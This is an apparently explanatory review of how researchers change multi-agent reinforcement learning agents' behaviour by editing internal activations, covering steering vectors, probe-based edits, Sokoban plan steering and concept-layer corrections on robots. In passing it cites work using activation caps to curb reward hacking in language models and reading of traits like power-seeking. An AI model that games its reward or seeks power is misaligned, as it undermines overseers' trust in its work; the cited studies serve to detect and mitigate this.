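# Changing the behaviour of multi-agent reinforcement learning agents by intervening on their internal representations

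## What is a representation-level intervention on an agent that learned alongside others?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly receives an observation (such as the positions of nearby robots or the state of a chess board), picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to make its total reward over time as large as possible. The agent's policy is the function that maps an observation to a choice of action. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, which is a stack of layers. Each layer uses learned weights to combine the numbers it receives into a new vector of numbers, which it passes to the next layer. The vector a layer produces for one input is called an activation, and an agent's activations together form its internal representation.

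A representation-level intervention is a change to an agent's activations, or to the way training shapes them, made in order to change the agent's behaviour. Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation that turns an observation into an action. They change with every observation, even in a frozen policy, which is one whose weights stay fixed because training has stopped.

### Agents that learn together

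In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard cooperative case, in which all the agents act at once at each step, each using only its own observations, and the team receives a single shared reward. In a competitive game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. Football combines cooperation within each team with competition between teams.

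Under partial observation, a single observation may leave out most of what an agent needs, and Amato notes that a policy reacting only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history. Networks with memory carry part of their activation over to the next step, so an edit to that part carries over too.

Designers usually train teams of reinforcement learning agents centrally and then let the agents act separately. During training, the algorithm may use anything available in the simulator, including the true state of the world and the other agents' policies. After training, each agent has only its own observations, so an edit made to its internal representations at that stage must also rely on local information unless someone adds a communication channel.

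Many teams also use parameter sharing, in which all agents run on one set of weights. Data from every agent trains the same network, which speeds up learning. The agents can still behave differently because they observe different things, and designers often add a label to each agent's input. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) includes such a label because sharing can make players too alike. In competitive games, according to *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), sharing with a label amounts to simple self-play, where a policy trains against itself. Because teammates share a network, someone editing activations can apply the same edit to one player or to the whole team, though the activations being edited will differ between players.

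### The policy in two halves

Pick one layer of the network. Let F stand for all the computation up to and including that layer, and G for all the computation after it. For an observation o and an action a,

h = F(o), a = G(h).

An intervention on a frozen policy replaces the activation h with an edited activation h′ before the second half of the policy, G, runs, so the action becomes a = G(h′). If the policy is stochastic, G produces a probability for each action and the agent samples one. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) splits its robot policy into two halves in this way.

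For example, suppose h has two entries, which G uses as scores for going left and going right. G turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. With h = (1, 0), the probability of left is e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73. Adding 2·(0, 1) to h reverses the preference without changing the observation or the weights. The scores become 1 and 2, so the probability of right is e²/(e¹ + e²) = 0.73.

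Here (0, 1) is a steering vector and 2 is its strength. *STR* (2026) specifies such an edit by its site in the network, its direction and its strength. The right direction is obvious in this example, but in a real network, G may be many layers deep, and finding a useful direction takes most of the effort.

Addition is only one possible edit. The table applies several edits to the same h = (1, 0), where v is a direction of length one. The settings are made up for illustration.

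| Edit | Formula | Setting | h′ | P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | h′ = h | | (1, 0) | 0.27 |
| Add a vector | h′ = h + αv | α = 2, v = (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.73 |
| Scale | h′ⱼ = mⱼhⱼ | m = (3, 3) | (3, 0) | 0.05 |
| Overwrite | h′ = F(o₂) | o₂ is another observation | (0, 1) | 0.73 |
| Ablate a direction | h′ = h − (v·h)v | v = (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.50 |
| Cap | h′ = h − max(0, v·h − τ)v | v = (1, 0), τ = 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.38 |
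| Replace by a prediction | h′ = E(recent activations) | E is a trained predictor | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.67 |

In this example, scaling by a positive multiplier cannot make right the more likely action, because the entry for right is zero and stays zero. An affine edit, mⱼhⱼ + cⱼ, avoids this problem by also adding an offset.

The edits also differ in how much they depend on the situation. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) added a vector of fixed size. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) used a cap on a language model. A cap does nothing until the activation's component along v passes the threshold τ, and then removes only the excess. The same paper's "floor" tops up a component that is too small. Closed-loop editing goes further and recomputes the size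 of the edit at each step from the agent's current situation. The last row of the table comes from *Latent Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2025), in which a predictor supplies a substitute activation for quadrotors at risk of a collision.

### Other places to intervene

Someone who wants different behaviour could instead change the observation, giving a = G(F(o′)). Changing a language model's prompt is an example. They could also leave the network alone and correct its output, a′ = a + Δa, as some robot controllers do. Changing the reward affects a finished policy only through retraining, which changes the weights and hence F and G themselves.

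Editing h can produce an activation h′ that F could not produce from any o. Turner and colleagues saw this as an opportunity, because a language model might be able to write eloquent mathematical prose even if no prompt would bring it out. It is also a risk, because G never received such activations during training.

Editing activations can have the same effect as changing weights. If the next layer computes Wh + b, adding αv to h gives Wh + (b + αWv), which is the same as changing the constant b. Turner and colleagues liken steering vectors to "virtual bias terms". Edits that depend on the current activation, such as a cap, cannot in general be folded into a constant. Weight changes can also be reversible. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) describes how engineers can store the difference between fine-tuned and original weights, then scale or subtract it. In practice,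 a steering vector is usually far smaller than that difference and leaves the original network untouched.

### Reading an activation and measuring an edit

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reading, or finding where a network represents something, from control, or changing that representation. The usual tool for reading is a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the network's activations. For example, a probe might use a driving agent's activations to predict whether the car ahead is about to turn.

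A successful probe shows that h contains the information, but not that G uses it. If the tiny example had a third entry that recorded a rival's position and G ignored that entry, a probe would recover the position perfectly, but editing the entry would never change a move. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) checked for use more directly in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* by calculating how fast an output changes as the activation moves a small step along a direction. That rate is zero along the direction of the ignored entry.

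Individual entries of an activation often mix several properties, which makes them awkward to edit one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites h as a longer vector ℓ with few non-zero entries, and then converts ℓ back into an approximation of h. Its training minimises

‖h − D(E(h))‖² + λ‖E(h)‖₁,

where E here is the encoder, D is the decoder and λ sets how strongly training favours zeros. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous entries in ℓ. An engineer can then change one entry of ℓ and decode the result. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes this as potentially more targeted than modifying the full activation. There is a cost, however. Reconstruction is imperfect, so passing h through the autoencoder can alter behaviour even when nobody edits anything. A fair test needs that unedited reconstruction as a comparison, alongside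 the original policy.

The remaining tool measures how much an intervention has changed the policy. KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities. If π(a) is the original probability of an action and π′(a) the edited one, then

KL(π‖π′) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π′(a)],

where the sum runs over all actions. It is zero when the two sets match. In the left-right example it comes to 0.46. A policy-change budget is a cap on this number, and it makes comparisons fairer, since one method could otherwise beat another simply because someone had turned it up higher.

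Poupart and colleagues convert a divergence budget ε into a strength with the formula α = √(2ε/s), where s measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to a small step along v. In the example, s is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. A budget of 0.1 then gives a strength of about 1.01, which makes left and right almost equally likely. The actual divergence is 0.11, slightly over budget, because the formula is an approximation for small steps. At a strength of 2, the approximation gives a divergence of 0.39, but the true value is 0.46. Anyone who relies on such a budget should therefore measure the actual divergence.

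### Where the idea came from

Kim and colleagues studied image classifiers. They trained a linear classifier to separate a network's activations for, say, striped images from its activations for random images, and took the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the network's direction for "striped". They could then measure how sensitive the label "zebra" was to that direction. They did not use the direction to steer the network, although researchers working on image generation had already shifted pictures along a "smile" direction by 2016.

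Researchers have steered language models through their activations since at least 2020, when one method used a separate classifier to adjust the activations as the model generated text. A 2022 method extracted steering vectors from a frozen model, but each new vector required its own optimisation. Activation addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a classifier nor optimisation. It subtracts the activation for one prompt from that for another, such as "Hate" from "Love", and adds the difference to the model's activations as it generates text. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, an older language model, more than 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. Zou and colleagues then read and controlled properties such as honesty and power-seeking, in work they called representation engineering.

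Game-playing networks were among the early targets of these interventions. *Activation Engineering*, an index page on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists posts from March 2023 about steering a maze-solving network, two months before its post on GPT-2-XL. Zou and colleagues also point to earlier edits of a network that played the board game Othello. Learned robot policies followed in 2025 with the quadrotor work, which Das and colleagues call the first of its kind. Closed-loop edits for quadrotor teams appeared in 2026, as did Poupart and colleagues' steering vectors for chess and football policies.

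### Why small edits can have large effects

A policy acts in a loop. The edited action changes the environment, which changes the agent's next observation and then its next activation. A language model also generates text in a loop, since its earlier words become part of its input. But an agent's next observation also depends on the physics of its world and the responses of other agents, who now receive different observations as well.

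Suppose an edit changes the chosen action on one step in a hundred, independently each time. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one changed action is 63% for one agent and above 99.9% for eight agents carrying the same edit. After the first change, the episode may drift into situations that the agents rarely met in training. A robust policy can recover, but recovery is not guaranteed. In the simulated quadrotor tests of Das and colleagues, replacing a whole activation instead of selected parts raised total collisions from 5,623 without editing to 67,951.

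The effect of an edit also depends on the other agents, even within a single step. Suppose two agents meet head-on in a corridor, each using the tiny policy above. They pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. This happens 61% of the time without an edit, 39% with the steering vector added to one agent, and 61% with it added to both. The edited agent's action probabilities are identical in the last two cases, with the same KL divergence of 0.46, so measurements on that agent alone could not distinguish the harmful edit from the harmless one.

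## If a belief can be read from an agent's activations, can it be changed there?

A belief here is information in an agent's activations about something that matters to its task, such as where a teammate is heading. The earliest evidence is only about reading beliefs. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three simulated agents to cover three landmarks, one each, without assigning any agent a particular landmark. Each agent observed its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and its teammates, 14 numbers in all. Its policy had two hidden layers of 128 units each.

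The researchers then froze the policies, recorded 4,000 episodes and trained linear probes to predict, from one agent's activations, the landmark where another agent would finish. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and were more accurate later in the episode. Probes on the second hidden layer were less accurate. Probes on the agent's observations did little better than guessing, and the actions gave almost no information.

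The observations must contain the information, because the network computes its activations only from them. But finding which teammate is closest to a landmark requires computing distances, which a weighted sum of coordinates cannot do. The first layer transforms the observation into a form that a linear probe can use.

If an agent nearly always goes to the same place, a probe can predict its destination without using its activations. Under the standard training method, one agent ended up at the same landmark in 99% of the successful episodes, so Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents in every episode of the version they probed. An extended paper, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), reported accuracies of 55–80% and suggested that they stayed below 100% because an agent only needs to work out whether its own landmark will be free, not which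 teammate will go where. Neither paper edited any activations, so both left open whether the policies used the information the probes found.

### Using a probe to edit

Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, turned probes into an editing tool. Their motivating example is a self-driving car that fails to notice another vehicle. A person can see the danger, but the car's network accepts only sensor data. The method puts the missing information into the network's activations in four steps:

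1. Train the agents on their task, then freeze the policy.
2. Record activations from one layer, along with the true value of some property s, such as whether another car is next to the intersection. Train a probe p to predict s from the activation h.
3. When the agent is running, choose the value s* that the probe should output.
4. Move h in small steps until p(h) is close to s*, then pass the edited activation to the second half of the policy, G.

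Each small step follows the gradient of the probe's loss L, which measures how far the probe's output is from s*:

h ← h − δ ∇L(p(h), s*)

Here δ is the step size and the gradient ∇L is the direction of change in h that raises the loss fastest. The paper prints this formula with a plus sign, which would increase the loss and push the probe's output away from s*. The experiments used a standard optimiser, which subtracts the gradient, so the mistake probably affects only the printed formula. Editing stopped after a set number of steps or once the loss fell below 0.001.

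With a linear probe for a yes-or-no property, this procedure is close to adding a steering vector. If the probe outputs the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) and the target is "yes", the usual loss is −ln p, and each step becomes

h ← h + δ(1 − p)w.

The activation always moves along the linear probe's weight vector w, in steps that shrink as p approaches 1. With a multi-layer probe, the direction can also change with h. In both cases, the calculation uses only the probe and doesn't account for how G will respond.

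### Redundant copies and dropout probes

A network may store the same information in several places. Suppose two entries of an activation are both +1 when a car is near and −1 when the road is clear, and the agent brakes only when the second entry is positive. A probe with weights (2, 0) and a probe with weights (1, 1) make identical predictions on every unedited activation. When the road is clear, the activation is (−1, −1). An edit based on the weights (2, 0) changes only the first entry, so it can flip the probe's output to "car" while the agent keeps driving. An edit based on (1, 1) that flips the probe's output makes both entries positive, so the agent brakes.

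Tucker and colleagues used dropout to favour the second kind of probe. Dropout sets a random subset of the probe's inputs to zero at each training step. A probe that relied on one copy of the information would fail whenever dropout removed that copy, so training spreads the weights over all the useful inputs. They could then switch dropout off during editing.

They also measured how much redundancy there was. Mutual information, written I(S, Z), is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The researchers split an activation Z into two halves, Z₁ and Z₂, and calculated

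R = I(S, Z₁) + I(S, Z₂) − I(S, Z).

If the halves of Z held separate information about S, their contributions would add up to the total, so R would be about zero. In one of the agents described below, S was the pattern of obstacles in the eight surrounding cells and Z had 128 entries. Each half of Z held about 0.7 nats of information about S and the whole held 0.8, so R = 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6 nats, which means that most of the information in one half was also in the other.

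These figures are estimates from a neural network trained to maximise a lower bound on mutual information. If the estimate for the whole activation were too low, the redundancy would look larger than it is. However, the researchers found positive redundancy in every activation they measured in both multi-agent tasks.

### Correcting agents that cannot see

In the first task, cars crossed an intersection on a grid, each choosing to go or stop at every time step. A car observed its own location and the eight cells around it. After training, the collision rate was under 1%. Tucker and colleagues then ran trials with two cars and hid all nearby traffic from one of them. Only 86% of these trials ended without a collision. When they edited the blinded car's activations to match the true traffic, using 50 gradient steps at every time step, the median share of collision-free trials across five trained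 teams rose above 99%.

Dropout rates from 0 to 0.8 made no significant difference. A rate of 0.9 lowered the success rate to 94%, perhaps because so much dropout kept the probes from learning the property well.

In the other task, which involved communication, a "parent" agent had to reach a stationary "child" on a five-by-five grid within 20 time steps while avoiding obstacles. The parent saw only its surroundings. The child observed its own location once, at the start, and could send messages in a code that the two agents had developed during training. All five teams learned to succeed every time. When the researchers then fed the child a false location, the parent never reached the child. Editing the child's activations to represent the true location raised the success rate to nearly 80%.

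This is a multi-agent effect in a strong sense, because correcting the child's activations changed where the parent went. The researchers did not need to understand the code used in the messages, because the trained networks still handled them.

The same approach helped parents that could not see obstacles, about half of which crashed without it. When both agents had faulty observations, editing both using probes with a dropout rate of 0.7 raised success from 0% to 72%. High dropout rates often helped in this task. Low rates sometimes did worse than no dropout when the researchers edited the child for only one or two time steps, a result they could not explain.

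The tests with faulty observations were narrow. The parent and child always started in the same two corners, and the child always received the same wrong location. The researchers compared their edits with no edit and with edits from probes trained without dropout, but not with random changes of the same size. The corrections were always true, whereas a human helper's corrections might be late or wrong.

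The teams performed almost perfectly with the correct observations, so restoring them would have solved all of these problems without editing activations. Editing is more useful when the helper has only part of the information. For example, the helper may know that a car is approaching but be unable to supply the full sensor reading that the network needs as input.

### A belief that could be read but not changed

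In a small personal project, Cao could read a belief from an agent's activations but could not change it by editing them. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Cao, 2026) trained two agents on a nine-by-seven grid with three corridors, each leading to a goal. Each agent knew its own goal but not its partner's, and the agents received a penalty if they collided. The network had memory and kept the layout of the grid, with a separate 32-number vector for each square.

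Cao trained probes to predict which corridor the partner would take. Their macro F1 score rose from 0.344 at the start of the episode, about what guessing would give, to 0.903 by step five. This score combines missed and false detections, averaged over the three corridors, and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Cao then added the probe's weight vector for a chosen corridor to the agent's activations during an episode. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next action but did not change its course. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor shifted the probabilities more than a random vector did, 1.35 times as much.

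Cao's preferred explanation is that the policy does not use the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor. The network may spread the information over many entries, and the later layers may respond to a different combination of them. The write-up includes no test of this explanation and no count of training runs or edited episodes.

The design of the task suggests another explanation. Each agent already has its own goal, so the partner's corridor matters only for avoiding a collision. A policy that fully used this information might still head for the same goal after the edit, perhaps with a short pause. An unchanged course is therefore weak evidence that the policy ignored the edit. A better test would measure whether the agent waits at a corridor entrance when the edit implies that its partner is about to enter.

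### Shared weights and claims about modelling others

Cao also cautions that the high probe score in the successful half of the experiment might reflect the similarity between the two agents rather than a general ability to infer what others intend. Both agents used the same weights, so the partner behaved as the agent itself would have with a different goal. Features that the network uses to plan its own route could then also serve to recognise the partner's route.

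The probe for the partner's goal scored no better than chance at the start and improved only as the partner moved, so the information must have come from observation rather than directly from the shared weights. It remains unknown whether the network could track a partner with a different policy. Tucker and colleagues' agents also shared weights, but this matters less for their results, which concern traffic, obstacles and an agent's own location rather than another agent's intentions.

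In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by training one agent with varied partners whose policies were separate and fixed. The agents made soup together in the video game Overcooked. Partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the trained agent could choose which of these jobs its partner did. The researchers tested the agent with 46 partners in five kitchens, with 20 random seeds for each combination.

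Probes on the agent's memory predicted the partner's speeds more accurately as each episode went on. They did much worse for an agent that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign them jobs. This suggests that networks store more about a partner when the information affects what they should do. However, the evidence comes from probes and behaviour, not from editing the stored information.

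### Why a direction that predicts may not control

Correlations between entries, like redundant copies, can make an accurate probe give a poor editing direction. Suppose the first entry of an activation rises with both a rival's closeness and the agent's own speed, while the second records only the agent's speed. To estimate how close the rival is, a good probe subtracts the second entry from the first. Adding that probe's weights to the activation raises the first entry, as intended, but also lowers the second, so G receives the activation of a slower agent.

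The general formula for the best linear probe, under standard assumptions, is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the property, and Σ describes how the entries vary together within each group. In the example, let Δμ = (1, 0), and let the entries have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. The formula gives w ∝ (1, −0.9). An edit along w would change the speed entry almost as much as the intended one, whereas an edit along Δμ would leave it alone.

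Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three language models. They compared the directions at the same level of side effects, measured by KL divergence on unrelated text. The best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment).

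Other language-model results also show that a high probe score is a poor guide to whether an edit will work. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with large effects on later layers, which made them much better for steering and largely preserved their accuracy. In medical language models, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence in individual cases and the effect of steering (r = −0.002).

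A third reason lies in G itself, which may turn a change in an activation into an unexpected action. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied this in a pretrained robot policy that moves mugs onto plates. They trained a probe to predict how an action would change a physical quantity q, such as a mug's height. They then worked backwards through G to find the change in h that would produce a suitable action. In simplified form, the direction is

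d = J_G(h)ᵀ ∇q(a),

where ∇q(a) is the change in the action a that raises q fastest, and the matrix J_G(h) describes how a small change in h alters the action. The direction depends on the current situation, so the researchers recomputed it each time the robot planned its next actions.

These edits moved the quantity steadily in the intended direction in 138 of 140 tested states (20 for each of seven quantities). Edits along the direction of an ordinary probe for the quantity's current value did far worse, and typically moved four of the seven quantities the wrong way. For the white mug's height, the difference between a strong positive and a strong negative edit was 12.9 millimetres with the corrected direction and −2.2 millimetres with the ordinary one. The test involved a single robot, but the method needs only a probe and access to G, so researchers could try it on agents that learned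 together.

### When probe directions did change plans

Fixed additions worked much better in the study that inspired Cao's project, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). It examined a single agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless move can make a level impossible. The agent's network had three layers and, like Cao's, kept a vector of 32 numbers for every square.

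The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The probes used only the activation at that square, yet they did far better than probes on the observation. The researchers could therefore draw the agent's apparent plan as arrows on the board.

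To test whether the agent followed this plan, they built levels with a short route and a longer one. Without an edit, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the square where the longer route began. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. They made 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The table gives the average success rates for five trained probes and five random ones of similar size.

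| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes clearly worked better, but random vectors still succeeded up to a third of the time on average. For the agent's route, their standard deviations were about as large as the averages or larger, so some random vectors must have worked often and others hardly ever. A comparison with only one or two random vectors, which may be all that Cao's involved, could therefore overstate or understate the advantage of trained probes.

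Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, the agent failed unless it had extra time to compute before moving. Adding suitable probe vectors allowed it to solve levels without the extra time. At the second layer, vectors for the agent's own route were highly successful, but vectors for the box's route did no better than random ones.

The layer with the most accurate probe was often not the best layer to edit. In the main agent, probes for the box's direction were most accurate at the second layer, but edits to the box's route worked best at the third. In a nine-layer version, these edits worked far better at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though layer 8's probes were slightly more accurate. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers hold the plan but only one of them can change it.

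### What separates success from failure?

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the cause of Cao's negative result.

| Experiment | Property edited | Network | Type of edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, traffic | Whether a car is near the intersection | No memory or grid layout | Gradient steps | Collision-free trials rose from 86% to over 99% |
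| Tucker and colleagues, lost child | The child's own location | Memory, no grid layout | Gradient steps | Success rose from 0% to nearly 80% |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Next move or push at a square | Memory and grid layout | Fixed vectors at chosen squares | 56–99% took the longer route |
| Cao, corridors | The partner's corridor | Memory and grid layout | Fixed vector | Course did not change |

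Gradient steps are not essential, because Bush and colleagues succeeded with fixed vectors. The steps may still help by adjusting the size of the edit. Cao reports only one strength, 1.0. That strength was enough for Bush and colleagues' main agent, but they had to multiply the vectors by four in the nine-layer agent and in another with a different architecture. They also found that overly strong vectors failed, probably because these produced activations unlike any that occurred in training. Testing a range of strengths would be an easy first check on Cao's result.

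The duration of the edits may matter too. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits for much of the episode, and Tucker and colleagues found that editing the lost child for more time steps always helped.

Cao suspects that the type of property matters, because a partner's choice of corridor is further removed from the next action than a single move is. The lost child complicates this explanation, because editing its location worked even though the location affected the parent's moves only through messages between the two agents. A better predictor may be whether the policy needs the information to earn its reward. The parent could not find the child without knowing its location, whereas an agent in the corridor task could usually reach its own goal without knowing its partner's goal.

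The property must also match the way the network organises information. Bush and colleagues tried to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead, using probes with 64 times as many parameters as those for single squares. These larger probes did only slightly better than probes applied to the observation. The agent seemed to store its plan by location rather than as a sequence of moves.

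Architecture alone cannot explain the failure, since Cao used a modified version of Bush and colleagues' network. Edits can work without a grid layout, as they did in Tucker and colleagues' networks, but a grid makes them more precise. Cao next tested pretrained Overcooked agents, whose network compressed the whole kitchen into 64 numbers. Adding the probe's direction for a dish lowered the team's score by 20 points, but Cao could not tell why, because the edit did not specify where the dish was or who was holding it.

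To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary one factor at a time in the same trained team. They could compare the probe's direction, the difference between average activations, a direction calculated through G and a large set of random vectors, all under the same limit on policy change. The property they test should be one that the team has been shown to need. Designers who control the training could instead build in a concept layer, so that the action depends on the chosen property from the start.

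## What changes when representations are shaped during training?

Someone who edits a frozen policy has to work with whatever representation it learned. Designers who control the training can shape the representation, either by giving some of its entries known meanings or by penalising unwanted patterns of activations.

### A layer with named entries

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built what they call concept policy models for teams of robots. Partway through the network is a concept layer, which learns to output quantities that a person has chosen in advance, such as the distance to an opponent. If x is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute from the observation, the rest of the policy is

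c = C(x), r = R(x), a = G(c, r).

Here c holds the concepts, and the vector r is the residual path, an optional set of extra entries for anything else the policy needs. A "hard" model has no residual path, so the action depends on the concepts alone. A "soft" model has both c and r.

Training requires the true value vᵢ of every concept at every step, which a simulator can supply. The network minimises

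L = L_RL + 10 Σᵢ Lᵢ(vᵢ, cᵢ),

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and Lᵢ penalises errors in concept i. For a number such as a distance, Lᵢ is the squared error. For a category, it is the focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct category. The factor (1 − p)^γ shrinks the contribution of easy cases so that rare categories still affect the training. With the common setting γ = 2, a case with p = 0.9 counts for 1% of its usual weight.

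To correct a mistake, someone then only has to overwrite cᵢ with the right value, and G computes the action from it. There is no direction or strength to tune, because G learned during training how to use that entry.

A residual path complicates this, since it might carry a second copy of a concept that the overwriting would miss. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore "whiten" the combined vector z = (c, r), which means transforming it so that its entries are uncorrelated:

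z′ = Σ^(−1/2)(z − μ).

Here μ is the average of z over a batch of training data, and Σ describes how the entries of z vary together. Thorough whitening tended to make training less stable, so the researchers used an approximate method and stopped after two iterations, which leaves some correlation in place. Even perfect whitening would not fully separate the concepts from the residual. Suppose a concept takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and a residual entry equals its square. Their correlation is zero, but you can still tell from the residual entry whether the concept is 0.

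### Correcting robots that play tag

The researchers tested the models in a game between equal-sized teams of attackers and defenders. An agent on either team can tag an opponent that is close by and in front of it, which removes that opponent from play. Attackers try to reach a goal location, and defenders win if they tag every attacker or keep them from the goal until time runs out.

Only the defenders learned, and they all shared one policy. The attackers followed one of three fixed strategies, with some noise: sweep in from the left, sweep in from the right, or move at random. The results therefore don't cover opponents that adapt.

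The hard models had five concepts. Range is whether an opponent is close enough to tag, Strategy is which of the three attacking strategies is under way, and Target is which attacker this defender should pursue. Orientation and Position are the relative angle and distance of each attacker. The soft models had only Range, Strategy and Target, plus a residual path. A baseline policy had no concepts.

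In the corrected games, a program with access to the true values (an algorithmic oracle) replaced every wrong concept at every time step. The table gives the defenders' win rates. In simulation, the researchers trained each model twice and played 100 episodes with each copy. They also played 20 real episodes per condition, using four small wheeled robots in an area about 1.8 metres square. The robots used policies trained only in simulation.

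| Setting | No concepts | Hard, uncorrected | Hard, corrected | Soft, uncorrected | Soft, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated 2v2 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Simulated 3v3 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Simulated 5v5 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Real robots, 2v2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Only one correction made a significant difference in the researchers' statistical tests. It raised the hard model's win rate on real robots from 0.25 to 0.95, or from 5 wins out of 20 to 19. The gain from 0.78 to 0.86 in simulated 5v5 could be due to chance, as could the soft model's drop on real robots, where it won two fewer games.

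The hard model needed little correction in simulation, where its error in the angle to an opponent was typically about 18 degrees. On the real robots, the error was about 107 degrees, and the model's Target value was wrong 92% of the time. Real robots accelerate and turn differently from simulated ones, and the network's earlier layers did not handle the difference. Because the concepts are named, anyone monitoring the layer could have seen which values were wrong.

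The baseline's win rate on real robots was 0.35, higher than that of either uncorrected concept model, though only two episodes separated it from the hard model. The baseline had learned to drive in circles while constantly tagging. This works moderately well whatever the attackers do, so errors about the attackers hardly matter. It also makes the baseline a weak comparison in simulation, where the hard models also had the advantage of expert labels throughout training. A stronger comparison would give an ordinary policy the labelled quantities as extra inputs.

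When the oracle overwrites all five concepts in a hard model, G receives nothing that the earlier layers compute. The score of 0.95 is therefore G's win rate with perfect inputs, which means the fault is in the earlier layers. This also suggests a simpler remedy, because a motion-capture system already supplied every robot's position and orientation. A short program could have calculated the angles and distances from these and passed them straight to G.

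### Why a residual path resists correction

Suppose a concept and a residual entry both encode the angle to an attacker, and G turns the robot by the average of the two. The attacker is straight ahead, at 0 degrees, but both entries are 90. If someone overwrites the concept with 0, the robot still turns by 45 degrees. Nobody can tell what the residual entry should be, because it has no agreed meaning.

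This matches the conjecture of Zabounidis and colleagues about the soft model. Its residual path had to carry the angles and distances, since it had no concepts for them, and the move to real robots corrupted that information too. But the soft model differed from the hard model in two ways, since it had a residual path and lacked two concepts. When the researchers corrected only Range, Strategy and Target in the hard model, it won just 0.20 of its games on real robots, so leaving angles and distances uncorrected is enough to explain the soft model's failure. To learn whether a residual path does further harm, someone would have to test a soft model with all five concepts.

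The residual path helped in simulation. With only Range, Strategy and Target, the hard model won 23% of its 2v2 games, while the soft model won 51%. However, the soft model's results varied widely between training runs, and it failed to learn a good policy in 5v5.

### Partial corrections and forced values

Correcting some of the concepts was not always better than correcting none. These are the win rates of the 2v2 hard model:

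| Concepts corrected | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Range, Strategy, Target | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Orientation, Position | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All except Strategy | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| All five | 0.84 | 0.95 |

On real robots, correcting Range and Target as well as the angles and distances lowered the win rate from 0.80 to 0.60. Zabounidis and colleagues report that these extra corrections made the network's predictions of Strategy worse, and they think this made the defenders lose more games. The concept layer comes after the network's memory, so an overwritten value can affect later predictions only by changing how the defenders move and therefore what they observe. The earlier layers then predict the attackers' strategy less accurately from those observations. The researchers also noticed that defenders with only Orientation and Position corrected collided more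 with other agents, which made them easier to tag.

Both explanations are plausible, but the gap between 0.80 and 0.60 is only four episodes out of 20, and the differences in simulation are small. Partial corrections also risk giving G inputs unlike those it received in training, such as an opponent within tagging range but half the field away.

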